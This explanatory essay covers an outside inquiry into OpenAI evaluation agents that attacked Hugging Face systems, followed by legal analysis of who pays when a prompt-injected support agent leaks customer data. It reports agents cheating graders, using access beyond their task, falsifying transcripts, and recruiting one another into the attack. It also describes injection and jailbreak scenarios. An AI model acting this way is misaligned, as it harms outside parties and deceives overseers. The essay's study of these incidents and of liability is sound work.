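The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it labeled about 60% as trying to learn about the grader and about 30% as looking for solutions or records, but the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's own report puts more emphasis on agents trying to find or steal solutions. The difference matters for prevention because keeping solutions off the internet would not have stopped an agent trying to learn about the grader.

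There is good evidence that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that thought the attack was part of its assignment, though they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that tried to.

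This fits the narrow definition of misalignment. A mistake also contributed, because much of the effort came from a false assumption about the grader.

The agents' behavior also shows that a cover-up is a weak test of whether an agent knew it was doing wrong. The agents often reasoned about fooling the grader and getting past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide anything from people. In a test like Kimi's, with a human reviewer, many of them might have seemed unaware that they were doing anything wrong.

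Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the examined transcripts. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, but the researchers can't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both the 7% finding and OpenAI's statement could be true if the graders and monitors used different records from the ones the investigators received.

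In the outside inquiry, Wijk and colleagues could not complete the second half of a model-forensics investigation, which is to test explanations by running the model in changed situations. They could read the reasoning of the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, but they could not run it because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers.

OpenAI's figures do support one explanation, that impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat. The 198 tasks that no model has ever solved make up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part, although they had more time to find the board. An impossible task doesn't excuse the attack, since an agent could have stopped and reported failure.

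OpenAI also tested models with the instructions and harness of its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, they attacked infrastructure outside the task less than a hundredth as often as they did with the simpler setup used for research. The behavior evidently depends heavily on context, but the test changed the instructions and the harness together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

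OpenAI traced the underlying disposition to training, which had unintentionally rewarded it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that both cheating and the probing of systems outside the task increased during training runs that contributed to the research model.

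### Agents recruited by other agents

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face found the message board, read about the attack already in progress, and joined in. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% took part.

The messages worked much like an indirect prompt injection, since text that didn't come from the user diverted an agent from its task. An investigator with only one recruit's transcript might reasonably have suspected a hijack. But other OpenAI agents had written the messages, and the agent that started the main board posted its request for help without orders from anyone, after concluding that its task was impossible. Only someone with the records of many agents could see that the chain of influence began inside OpenAI's evaluation.

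Some agents strongly influenced others. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The coordinator also had agents recruit others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruit's chance of passing its own task. One recruit agreed, then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent argued that the recruit had nothing left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others, and told it to "please honor commit". The recruit apparently went ahead.

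The agents' own dispositions also mattered. Many found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat. In the sample of 100, only 25 joined because of an assignment or a division of labor, while 97 wanted information about the grader. Agents could also decline, as one did when it called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Messages from other agents could restrain an agent as well as recruit it. When one agent proposed emailing a real researcher for access to data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

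Even the willingness to follow other agents may come from training. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and believes this also led them to cooperate through improvised channels. If so, the messages and the agents' willingness to follow them are hard to treat as separate causes, because training made the agents responsive to such messages.

With access to the model, an investigator could separate them to some extent by restarting a recruit from just before it found the board:

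- **Remove the board.** If the agent still tries to cheat but never attacks Hugging Face, the disposition to cheat was its own and the messages supplied the target.
- **Keep the technical information but delete the requests.** This would show whether the agent needed to be asked, or whether knowing that an attack was possible was enough.
- **Make the requests come from a stranger.** If the agent then refuses, its trust in fellow agents was an important cause.
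- **Give it a task it can solve.** If it then ignores the board, the impossible task mattered more than the messages.

The investigator would also need to try combinations of these changes, as with suspicious passages, and may find that both the messages and the impossible task were necessary.

Outsiders could also have exploited the board. Any agent could post under any name, and on July 13 one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Agents began to sign important messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. If an attacker had gained access to the board, a few false messages might have redirected hundreds of agents. In that case, a recruited agent that behaved in the same way would have been compromised.

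### Who should investigate

Hugging Face could describe what the agents had done to its systems, but OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, their messages and the models. Outside investigators therefore needed OpenAI's cooperation to investigate the agents' motives, and OpenAI had a strong interest in the result.

OpenAI agreed with the investigators on seven questions to examine and limited the period to June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. Agents had used similar message boards during training in May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's systems on July 19, but both events fell outside the period.

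The investigators' access improved as the work went on. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and began by providing about 80 transcripts that it had selected. It soon added about 200 more, but the combined set contained only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and by the end they had about 1,300 transcripts covering a little over 90% of the activity on the main board. They didn't discover until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of the records, so an inquiry limited to the original two days would probably have missed it.

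The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI supplied the computing, worth an estimated $400,000, for free. These analysis agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no specific lie in its analysis but aren't confident that they would have noticed one.

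OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. It also gave feedback on structure, emphasis and tone. The report states that, apart from the redactions it mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

Critics argued that an inquiry on these terms was not independent. OpenAI had a say over the questions, could cut the text, and would decide whether to invite the same people next time. Several objected to using a model involved in the incident to analyze it. One argued that the investigators should have withdrawn, or protested publicly, if they couldn't examine how the agents' coordination began. Another wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, required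 by law if companies won't grant it.

Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. They write that these concerns affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their claims and conclusions, and they took no payment beyond the free computing. They also praise OpenAI for answering their questions and providing more data on request.

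The investigators published evidence of falsified transcripts and differed from the company in what they emphasized about motive, which gives some reason to trust them. But the objection about scope would stand even if the whole report were accurate, because the agreement ruled out questions whose answers might have been the most damaging to OpenAI. The investigators' concession also makes it harder to judge what they left out or played down.

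If investigators had a legal right of access, they would have less need to keep a company's goodwill. The right would have to cover the model as well as the transcripts, so that they could test their explanations by experiment. They would still depend somewhat on the company's staff. Wijk and colleagues, for example, spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had assembled the data it gave them.

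## Principles for dividing responsibility

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had email accounts, memory and unrestricted command-line access to their own virtual machines. Without its owner's knowledge, one agent deleted the owner's entire mail server while protecting a secret for somebody else. The paper lists five parties that might be at fault, without choosing among them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of the harness, and the company whose training made the model so pliable. Choosing is difficult partly because "responsible" has several meanings, and each can apply to a different party.

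### Causing, deserving blame, paying and repairing

A party can be responsible for a leak because it caused the leak, deserves blame for it, owes compensation, or has to fix what went wrong. Suppose replays show that the hidden paragraph made the retailer's agent email forty customers' records to a stranger, and nobody can find the attacker.

The attacker, the builder and the retailer all caused this leak, in the sense that it would not have happened without them. The attacker deserves most of the blame, as the only one who wanted the leak. Somebody less blameworthy has to compensate the customers, or they will bear the loss. The repair may fall to the supplier of the mail connector, which did nothing wrong but may be able to add a limit on recipients faster than anyone else.

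Someone can also cause harm without deserving blame when no outsider is involved. Axios reports in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that an Australian user asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. His request led to this, but he may not have expected the agent to do anything like it.

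When people confuse the four meanings, a company has a reason to delay compensating customers and releasing a fix, because it may think either will look like an admission of fault.

### Six criteria for placing the loss

Someone has to bear the customers' loss. Writers on liability use several criteria to decide who should, and in the retailer's case those criteria lead to different answers.

| Criterion | Question | Likely answer when the attacker can't be found |
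|---|---|---|
| Intent | Who meant to cause the harm? | Nobody within reach |
| Control over permissions | Who decided what the agent could do? | The retailer, and the builder if it set broad defaults |
| Foreseeability | Who could have expected such an attack? | The retailer, the builder and the model developer |
| Cheapest prevention | Who could have prevented the leak at the lowest cost? | The builder for some precautions, the retailer for others |
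| Benefit | Who gains from the agent's work? | Mainly the retailer, but also the companies it pays |
| Ability to pay | Who can compensate the customers? | Whoever is largest or insured, often the model developer |

Establishing who intended the harm identifies the worst offender, but it does not compensate the customers or settle whether anyone else was careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that when a user jailbreaks a model by talking it out of its safety instructions, the developer does not intend the model's crimes, so the question becomes whether the developer was negligent. The same reasoning applies when a hidden paragraph, rather than a user, causes the model to abandon its instructions.

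Control over permissions is a more useful criterion, but it has to include control that a company could have exercised and didn't. Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that if companies answer only for what they control, they can escape liability by controlling less. A retailer that left its agent unsupervised would then be better off than one that supervised it.

People also tend to assume that whoever touched the system last was in control. Suppose the support employee had clicked "approve" on the email, as she had on two hundred others that day. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame for a failure, despite having had little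 control. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that people may click through approval requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. Kolt also discusses the opposite error, in which companies blame the computer. Both errors draw attention away from the people who set the agent's permissions months earlier and had time to consider them.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "downstream principle", under which whoever accepts an input is responsible for accepting it. Under it, the model is responsible for accepting what the agent sends, the agent for acting on the model's recommendations, and the tool's configuration for allowing access. The principle is useful for finding the points where a check could have stopped the email. But it doesn't determine how to divide the cost among the companies involved, because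 software can't pay and nearly every company accepted something.

Foreseeability has a similar weakness. Everyone in the industry knows that strangers will try to plant instructions in a support agent's inbox, though nobody could have predicted this particular paragraph. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that foreseeing a general class of failure can establish that a company owed some care, but can't divide fault among several companies. Kolt questions whether the law should require foreseeability at all for agents, because their behavior is unpredictable. That concern is weaker for hijacks, which AI companies publicly warn about.

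The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff proposed placing it on the party best able to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the result. A court doesn't have to make that comparison itself, because the party that will pay has a financial incentive to make it well.

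In an invented example, a filter that removes invisible text costs the agent's builder $50,000 and protects 500 retailers, which is $100 each. A retailer would pay $5,000 to make its own, so the builder should clearly make the filter. But each retailer knows its own database and could limit the agent to one customer's record at a time for $1,000, while the builder would have to spend $8,000 studying each retailer's database. The same leak therefore has two cheapest avoiders, one for each missing precaution, so it makes sense to apply the criterion to each precaution separately.

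The argument from benefit is that a company that profits from a risky activity should also bear the resulting losses. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) points out that some AI systems also benefit people who don't pay for them, as when a safer car protects other road users. Making companies pay for all the harm could then discourage useful products, so Herbosch suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies might cover part of it. This is a weak reason to spare the retailer, because it keeps most of the savings from its support agent.

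Kolt would allocate liability by each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it afterward. Relevant evidence includes access to safety-test results, the power to change the agent's design or operation, and technical and financial resources. His proposal works well when one company has all of these. It gives no clear answer when a small builder could have prevented the leak but can't pay for it, and a large model developer can pay but had no control over the database. Charging the developer would compensate the customers but give the builder little reason to be more careful.

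### The deployer, the developer or both

One reason to place the loss mainly on the deployer, here the retailer, is that it chose to use an agent and connected it to the database, knowing how sensitive the records were. It also keeps most of the savings, and the customers already know who it is. Herbosch emphasizes that deploying an agent is usually an active choice, and that a deployer can reduce the harm from even a poor system by relying on it less. If retailers had to pay for leaks, they would demand safer products, and builders would have to compete on security.

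That competition only works if retailers can judge what they are buying, and a published attack success rate may be a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against their own agent. Herbosch notes that even developers can't fully predict their systems, so it is nearly impossible for them to inform deployers completely. The newsletter secureagentics complains that AI providers sell products with security flaws they know they can't fix, disclaim liability in their terms of service, and leave the customer to pay.

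One advantage of placing the loss mainly on the developer is that a single improvement to a model or harness protects everyone who uses it. The developer also has test results that nobody else sees. Axios argues that liability gives companies a direct financial reason to find risks and build protections before release. Banking offers some precedent. The security writer Zeltser credits liability and regulation with driving each new round of defenses against payment fraud.

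But a model developer may not know what its customers have connected to the model. If the developer paid for every hijack, the retailer would have little reason to restrict its agent, and careful deployers would pay higher prices to cover careless ones. Heavy liability could also push capable companies out of the market. Kolt worries that if specialized agents were held to a higher standard than general ones, OpenAI and Google might leave specialized products to smaller companies that make less safe agents.

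Under joint responsibility, the forty customers could claim their full loss from either company, and the companies would then divide the cost between themselves. The customers would not have to work out whether the harness or the database access mattered more. The companies have the records to argue about that, and both would have a reason to take care.

Holding an agent's builder and the company that deploys it jointly responsible seems the fairest rule for customers, who chose neither the agent nor its builder, with the companies' own shares depending on which precautions each one neglected. The main drawback is that a company with a small share of the fault may pay for everything if the other is bankrupt. Each company may also take less care because it expects the other to bear part of the cost, and the one with more bargaining power may use the contract to pass its share back to the other.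 But these problems arise between companies that chose to do business together.

### Whether an unpreventable flaw is an excuse

A developer can object that nobody should be held liable for failing to do the impossible. No known method makes a language model fully resistant to planted instructions. If a developer used the best training available and published the remaining risk, it is hard to say what the developer did wrong.

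Even if the flaw cannot be prevented, much of the damage can be. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities that together make data theft much easier: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. One proposed safeguard is never to give an agent all three at once. The retailer's agent had all three. If it had been unable to email unknown addresses, the hidden paragraph would have done little damage. Someone chose to give broad permissions to a component known to be vulnerable to hidden instructions.

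Software outside the model can also separate instructions from data. A design called CaMeL turns the user's request into a restricted program, then tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules on what the program may do with it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this prevents untrusted data from silently taking over the agent's commands. Being unable to stop a model from being tricked is therefore an excuse for the model's failure, but not automatically for the whole product's.

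But restrictions make an agent less useful, and some jobs seem to need all three capabilities. A support agent, for example, has to read strangers' emails, look up their accounts and write back. Even with every sensible limit, some attacks will succeed.

A flaw that nobody can prevent may excuse a company from blame while strengthening the case for making it pay. Herbosch explains the economics. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care, so victims bear any harm that remains after it has been careful. The rule may also fail to discourage a company from doing too much of a risky activity, even if it does it carefully. Under strict liability, a company pays even without fault, so it has to count the remaining harm as a cost of the activity. If careful retailers still occasionally leak records, strict liability makes them consider whether the agent is worth having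 at all.

This argument doesn't make the retailer solely responsible. A builder that ships an agent with broad permissions switched on has made much of the choice for its customers. A developer that advertises an agent for reading and answering email can hardly claim that those permissions were the retailer's idea. The developer's defense is strongest when it sold a general-purpose model, disclosed the weakness clearly, and had no part in deciding what the agent could access.

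### Four proposals applied to a hijack

The Frontier Model Forum wrote its account of shared responsibility with hijacking in mind. The Forum matches each precaution to the party that controls it, and adds that the permissions users grant determine how much damage is possible. This is a useful checklist of what each party could have done. But it is security guidance, and includes no rule for dividing losses or weighing one party's lapse against another's. The Forum's members are also AI developers, who benefit when others share the burden. Holding users responsible for the permissions they granted would be unfair to those who accepted default settings without understanding them.

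Herbosch builds his framework on three examples: a doctor who relies on an AI's mistaken reading of a scan, a partly self-driving car that hits a cyclist, and a client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool. None involves an attacker, but the cyclist's position is close to that of the forty customers. Neither the cyclist nor the customers could avoid a system they knew nothing about, so Herbosch would give them a claim against both the developer and the deployer. The deployer's duty of care rises with what it knows about the system and its limits, which encourages developers to inform deployers.

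That incentive has a loophole when an agent is hijacked. A developer can announce that prompt injection will never be fully solved, and that statement alone might raise every deployer's duty with almost no effort from the developer. The framework works better if it counts only information that helps with a decision, such as how often attacks succeed against this agent with these tools. Herbosch does say that the information should let deployers evaluate whether to rely on the system. Even good figures become outdated, though, because attackers adapt, which isn't a problem when a system misreads a scan.

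The "Reasonable Agent" standard in *Acting with AI* requires four features of an agent's design:

- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets confirmation before taking it.
- It shows its sources and its uncertainty when somebody may rely on its advice.
- It regularly checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The developer or deployer keeps logs that reveal tampering.

In one of Yao's four cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. None of the cases involves a hijacked agent, but the confirmation rule also applies well to hijacks. Sending customer records to a new address affects third parties and can't be undone, so the agent should have stopped for approval, whatever prompted it to send them. The approval has to come through a channel the agent can't imitate, and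 from a person who has time to read the request.

Yao's method for assigning liability works less well for hijacked agents, because it depends on whether the log connects the harmful step to the user's goal. If the step was an unauthorized means to that goal, the developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained is liable. If the agent substituted a new goal, the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. But an attacker can make the harmful step look connected to the user's goal. The hidden paragraph in the retailer's case claimed that refund audits required an export of accounts, so the export might appear in the log as a step toward answering the refund question. If the paragraph had simply demanded the records, the export would look like a new goal. The attacker's wording would then affect which company pays, even though the companies acted the same way in both cases.

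Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts use an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. The goals it was built to pursue are evidence of their intent, its predictions and risk warnings are evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of their care. A graph of the people, organizations and AI systems involved helps a court trace fault to the humans. The five case studies range from a car crash to price-fixing, but none involves a hijacked system.

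When an agent has been hijacked, evidence about goals is the easiest kind to misuse. The agent was pursuing the attacker's goal when it sent the file, so its behavior is weak evidence of what the builder wanted. A court would have to look at the objectives the builder designed, as Mukherjee and Chang recommend, and ignore the apparent purpose of that one run. Risk warnings are more helpful. If the builder's own detector flagged the email and the harness continued anyway, the builder can't plausibly claim that the attack was unforeseeable. A builder with no detector would have no such record against it, but Mukherjee and Chang would also hold developers responsible for risks that reasonable testing would have revealed.

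Their test of safeguards fits a hijack best. It compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size, and treats a failure to test the system against attackers as strong evidence of carelessness. They consider easily defeated safeguards unreasonable when sturdier ones were feasible. There may be no sturdy alternative for the model itself, so a court would also have to look at permissions and approvals.

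The companies' safeguards are a better basis for dividing the loss than the agent's apparent purpose, because the companies choose those safeguards, while the attacker supplies the purpose. Herbosch's approach gives customers the clearest protection, and Yao's confirmation rule gives the companies a concrete way to argue about their shares of the loss.

### When nobody can establish what happened

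Some investigations cannot establish what happened. Suppose no record survives of the session that might have contained a hidden paragraph. The retailer says an outsider hijacked its agent, and the builder says an employee ordered the export. Courts have heard similar arguments about ordinary computers. *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* (Brenner, Carrier and Henninger, 2004) describes several British cases in 2003 in which defendants blamed a Trojan horse, a malicious program that somebody installs without realizing what it does.

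The best-known Trojan defence case is *R v Caffrey*. Prosecutors accused Aaron Caffrey, aged 19, of an attack that severely slowed the Port of Houston's web systems in September 2001. *Trojan defence convinces UK jury*, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that he admitted belonging to a group of hackers. Both sides agreed that the attack came from his computer, but Caffrey said that intruders had used a Trojan to take control of it and plant the evidence. Examiners found attack tools but no trace of a Trojan. Caffrey said that it had deleted itself, but a prosecution expert testified that no such technology existed.

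The jury acquitted Caffrey unanimously after three hours. *Caffrey acquittal a setback for cybercrime prosecutions* (The Register, 2003) reported the reactions. His barrister asked how prosecutors could ever prove that somebody wasn't the victim of a Trojan. Neil Barrett, an expert witness for the prosecution, had hoped to show that an intruder would have left traces, and feared that the verdict would lead many other defendants to use the same defence.

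No published acquittal in an American criminal court rested mainly on this defense in the following decade. It was much more successful in civil cases, where it largely ended mass copyright suits against unnamed internet users.

Evidence of malware can also mislead in either direction. In another British case, the court acquitted Julian Green after an expert testified that his computer had 11 Trojans on it, according to UMass Amherst's *IP addresses, Peer-to-peer, and Probable Cause*. The Trojans made his account more believable than Caffrey's, but their presence didn't by itself prove that any of them had done what prosecutors accused him of. Forensics Wiki's *Legal issues* describes the opposite error, in which a Connecticut court convicted Julie Amero, a substitute teacher, of risking injury to children because of a computer infected with spyware. The conviction was later overturned.

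These criminal cases don't apply directly to disputes about compensation. A criminal court gives the defendant the benefit of reasonable doubt because a wrongful conviction is so serious. When customers seek compensation from a company, doubt has to count against one side. Herbosch points out that a loss stays with whoever suffered it, here the forty customers, unless a rule shifts it to someone else.

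A hijack would also have cleared Caffrey completely, but not the retailer. Its agent leaked the records in every version of events, and letting a stranger take control of the agent may itself be a failure of care. If the retailer and the builder are jointly responsible to the customers, the customers only have to prove that the agent leaked their records. Whether the agent was hijacked then matters mainly when the companies divide the cost.

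For that dispute, Yao suggests that missing or selectively kept logs should count against whichever party controlled the logging. A court could infer that the missing records were unfavorable to that party, or require it to prove its version of events. Without such a rule, a company could benefit from keeping no records. Rasch (2004), a former head of the US Justice Department's computer crime unit, had already recommended audit logs and strong access controls in response to the Trojan defense.

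The penalty for missing logs needs limits. A company may have had good reasons to delete a support agent's logs, since they contain customers' private messages. Logs can also be lost when a server fails during a routine move. Or the model developer may have held the missing record and deleted it after 30 days under its own policy, in which case it would be wrong to penalize the retailer. A reasonable rule would limit the penalty to the fact that the missing log would have settled. If the builder lost the approval records, a court might presume that nobody approved the email, but it shouldn't presume that the agent was misaligned. Deliberate deletion deserves a harsher response than accidental loss.

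The lesson of *Caffrey* and Amero's case applies most directly to individuals. If the retailer accuses its support employee of ordering the export, she may lose her job or face prosecution, and she has no access to the agent's records. The retailer should have to prove the accusation with stronger evidence than a logged click that the agent could have made itself. If the retailer failed to keep the log that would have settled the question, its absence should count in her favor.

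## Fault and liability in American law

Suppose the stranger who received the retailer's forty customer records used them to pose as the retailer and tricked the customers out of $100,000. Nobody can find the stranger, so the customers sue the retailer and the company that built the agent. They would rely mainly on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which American courts have developed case by case and which varies by state. Judges often consult the Restatements, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement is not binding unless a court adopts it.

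### What the customers have to prove

The most likely claim is negligence. The customers must prove that a company owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty, that the breach caused their loss, and that the law compensates losses of this kind.

Under section 7 of the Third Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. Under section 37, someone who had no part in creating the risk usually owes no such duty. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) explain in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* that contributing to a risk is enough to create the duty, even if somebody else then does the harm. By that reasoning, the retailer owed a duty once it let the agent both read email from strangers and search its whole customer database. The builder owed one too if it shipped the agent with those permissions switched on. The argument is weaker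 against the company that trained the model, which may not have known that the database existed.

A company breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would. The customers could use government guidance as evidence, although it isn't law. CISA and its partner agencies have told organizations never to give an agent broad access to sensitive data, and the retailer would struggle to explain why the agent needed access to every record to answer one refund question.

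The usual test of causation is whether the loss would have happened without the breach. The customers therefore only have to show that narrower permissions would probably have prevented the leak, not that the hidden paragraph caused it. That is much easier to show, because an agent can't send records it can't open.

Customers who lost money to the fraud have suffered a clear injury, but those who only fear future fraud are in a weaker position, especially in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people with misleading credit files could not sue for damages in federal court if nobody outside TransUnion had seen the files.

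### When the attacker's crime cuts off the claim

The retailer's obvious defense is that a criminal did this. According to the Restatement's drafters, judges once looked for the final cause of an injury, so a later wrongdoer's act could relieve everyone who had been careless earlier of liability. The Third Restatement rejects this approach. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. Section 34 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless.

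Goldberg and Zipursky give an example in which a carelessly made car stalls on a railway line and the train's engineer, who has plenty of time to stop, hits it on purpose. The carmaker isn't liable, because a deliberate collision is not among the risks that make an unreliable car dangerous. By contrast, the main danger of giving an agent broad access is that a stranger will trick it into misusing that access. That risk is what made the retailer's permissions careless, so section 34 would not protect the retailer.

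California uses the older term "superseding cause". Under its standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a careless defendant escapes liability by proving that a third party later committed a crime that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen. The defense fails if the defendant could have foreseen that type of crime, even if not the exact attack. AI companies publicly warn about planted instructions, so both the retailer and the builder would struggle to show that this attack was unforeseeable. The retailer would have a better argument if the attacker had put a backdoor in the model's training data, which few deployers could expect or detect.

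California's test comes from the Second Restatement. According to a textbook on Open Casebook, the Second and Third Restatements reach much the same results on this point. But Goldberg and Zipursky argue that the Third Restatement misdescribes what courts do. The Third Restatement treats enabling someone else's wrong as ordinary negligence and leaves most of the decision to juries, but judges often dismiss such claims before a jury hears them. In one case, the owner of buildings damaged in a terrorist bombing sued a fertilizer manufacturer, and a federal appeals court ruled that the manufacturer owed no duty.

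This matters more for some defendants than others. The model developer is somewhat like the fertilizer manufacturer, since it sold a general-purpose product that others connected to something dangerous. The retailer, by contrast, collected the records itself from people who trusted it with their information.

### Losses that are purely financial

The sections of the Third Restatement discussed so far concern physical harm, but the forty customers lost only money. American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence cases, partly because a single careless act can cost a great many people money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage.

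One of the exceptions may cover the retailer. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), criminals had stolen employees' personal data from a medical center and used it to file false tax returns. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court let the employees sue. It held that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care to protect it, and that neither the thieves' crime nor the rule on financial loss barred the claim. Other courts have used the rule to reject claims over stolen data, so the result depends on the state.

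Customers suing the retailer could compare themselves to these employees. That comparison would be harder to make against the builder, which never dealt with the customers. If a court accepted only the claim against the retailer, the builder might owe the customers nothing for negligence, even though it could have filtered out invisible text most cheaply.

Some statutes avoid this problem. California's consumer privacy law, for instance, lets people claim a fixed sum when a company's poor security exposes certain kinds of personal data, even if they can't prove a loss. Names and home addresses alone do not qualify.

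### Defective design

The customers could also claim that the agent was a defective product. Product liability focuses on the product's design more than on the maker's behavior. In many states, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

Nobody can offer a model that never follows planted instructions, so a claim aimed at the model would probably fail this test. A safer harness is easy to describe, since it could remove invisible text or require approval before the agent sends a file to a new address. The claim would therefore be stronger against the agent's builder than against a company that only supplied the model.

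The attacker's crime may also matter less in a case about defective design. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), someone threw concrete through a truck's allegedly defective windshield. A California appeals court ruled that the jury should not have received the instruction on superseding crimes. It reasoned that a flaw in the windshield had not caused the person to throw the concrete, so the instruction's test made no sense in that case.

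A builder could argue that a hijack is different because the attacker deliberately exploits the design flaw. Even if a court agreed and gave the instruction, the builder would still have to prove that it couldn't have foreseen such an attack.

A bigger obstacle is that courts may not treat software as a product. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and its claims include strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls it unusual to treat a chatbot as a product. Product liability also generally covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself, but not purely financial loss. It would therefore suit a patient whose medical device was switched off by a hijacked agent better than it suits the forty customers.

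### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Suppose the customers overcome these obstacles and win against both companies. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the unidentified attacker, 30% to the retailer as deployer, 10% to the builder as developer, and none to the customers. The amount they can collect depends on the state's rule for dividing liability.

- **Several liability.** Each company pays only its own share, so the retailer owes $30,000 and the builder owes $10,000.
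- **Joint and several liability.** The customers can collect the whole $100,000 from either company. A company that pays more than its share can then try to recover the excess from the other.
- **Section 14.** This rule comes from a separate volume of the Third Restatement, on apportionment. It applies to a party that is liable because it failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong. That party has to cover the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as its own.

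Section 14 clearly applies to the retailer if its permissions were careless because of the risk of a hijack. It should also apply to the builder if the jury found the builder careless for passing invisible text to the model, but not if the builder's only mistake was writing a faulty database search. The table shows what the customers could collect in total.

| Rule | Both companies can pay | Only the retailer can pay | Only the builder can pay |
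|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Section 14, applied to the retailer only | $100,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Section 14, applied to both companies | $100,000 | $90,000 | $70,000 |

Several liability leaves innocent customers to bear at least $60,000 of the loss. It also has the odd effect of reducing what a defendant owes for the same mistake when somebody else behaved worse. *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) gives the example of a patient who arrives at a hospital with a gunshot wound, receives careless treatment and dies, with damages of $100,000. If the shooting was a pure accident, the doctor may owe everything. If a careless hunter fired the gun, the jury might divide the fault equally, and the doctor would owe $50,000. If the shooter was a murderer, the jury might assign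 him 90% of the fault, and the doctor would owe $10,000.

This means that a careless retailer whose agent was hijacked would pay less if the attacker were more malicious. Juries do give criminals most of the fault. In three cases that Bublick cites, they assigned 75%, 80% and 85% to the criminal or fugitive, and most or all of the rest to a careless bar or careless public authorities.

Bublick also gives reasons to limit what careless parties pay. Heavy liability for other people's crimes can lead to expensive security measures that do little good, and courts worry about making a careless party pay more than the criminal. These concerns are reasonable, but a court can address them when it decides what precautions the retailer owed. Once a jury has found that the retailer should have restricted its agent to guard against hijackers, it makes little sense to reduce what the retailer pays because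 a hijacking occurred.

States differ widely in how they divide liability. In *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015), the Utah Supreme Court held that juries may assign fault to intentional wrongdoers as well as careless ones. Utah generally uses several liability, so the customers would probably collect $40,000 there. California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses, so in that state the customers could collect the full amount from either company.

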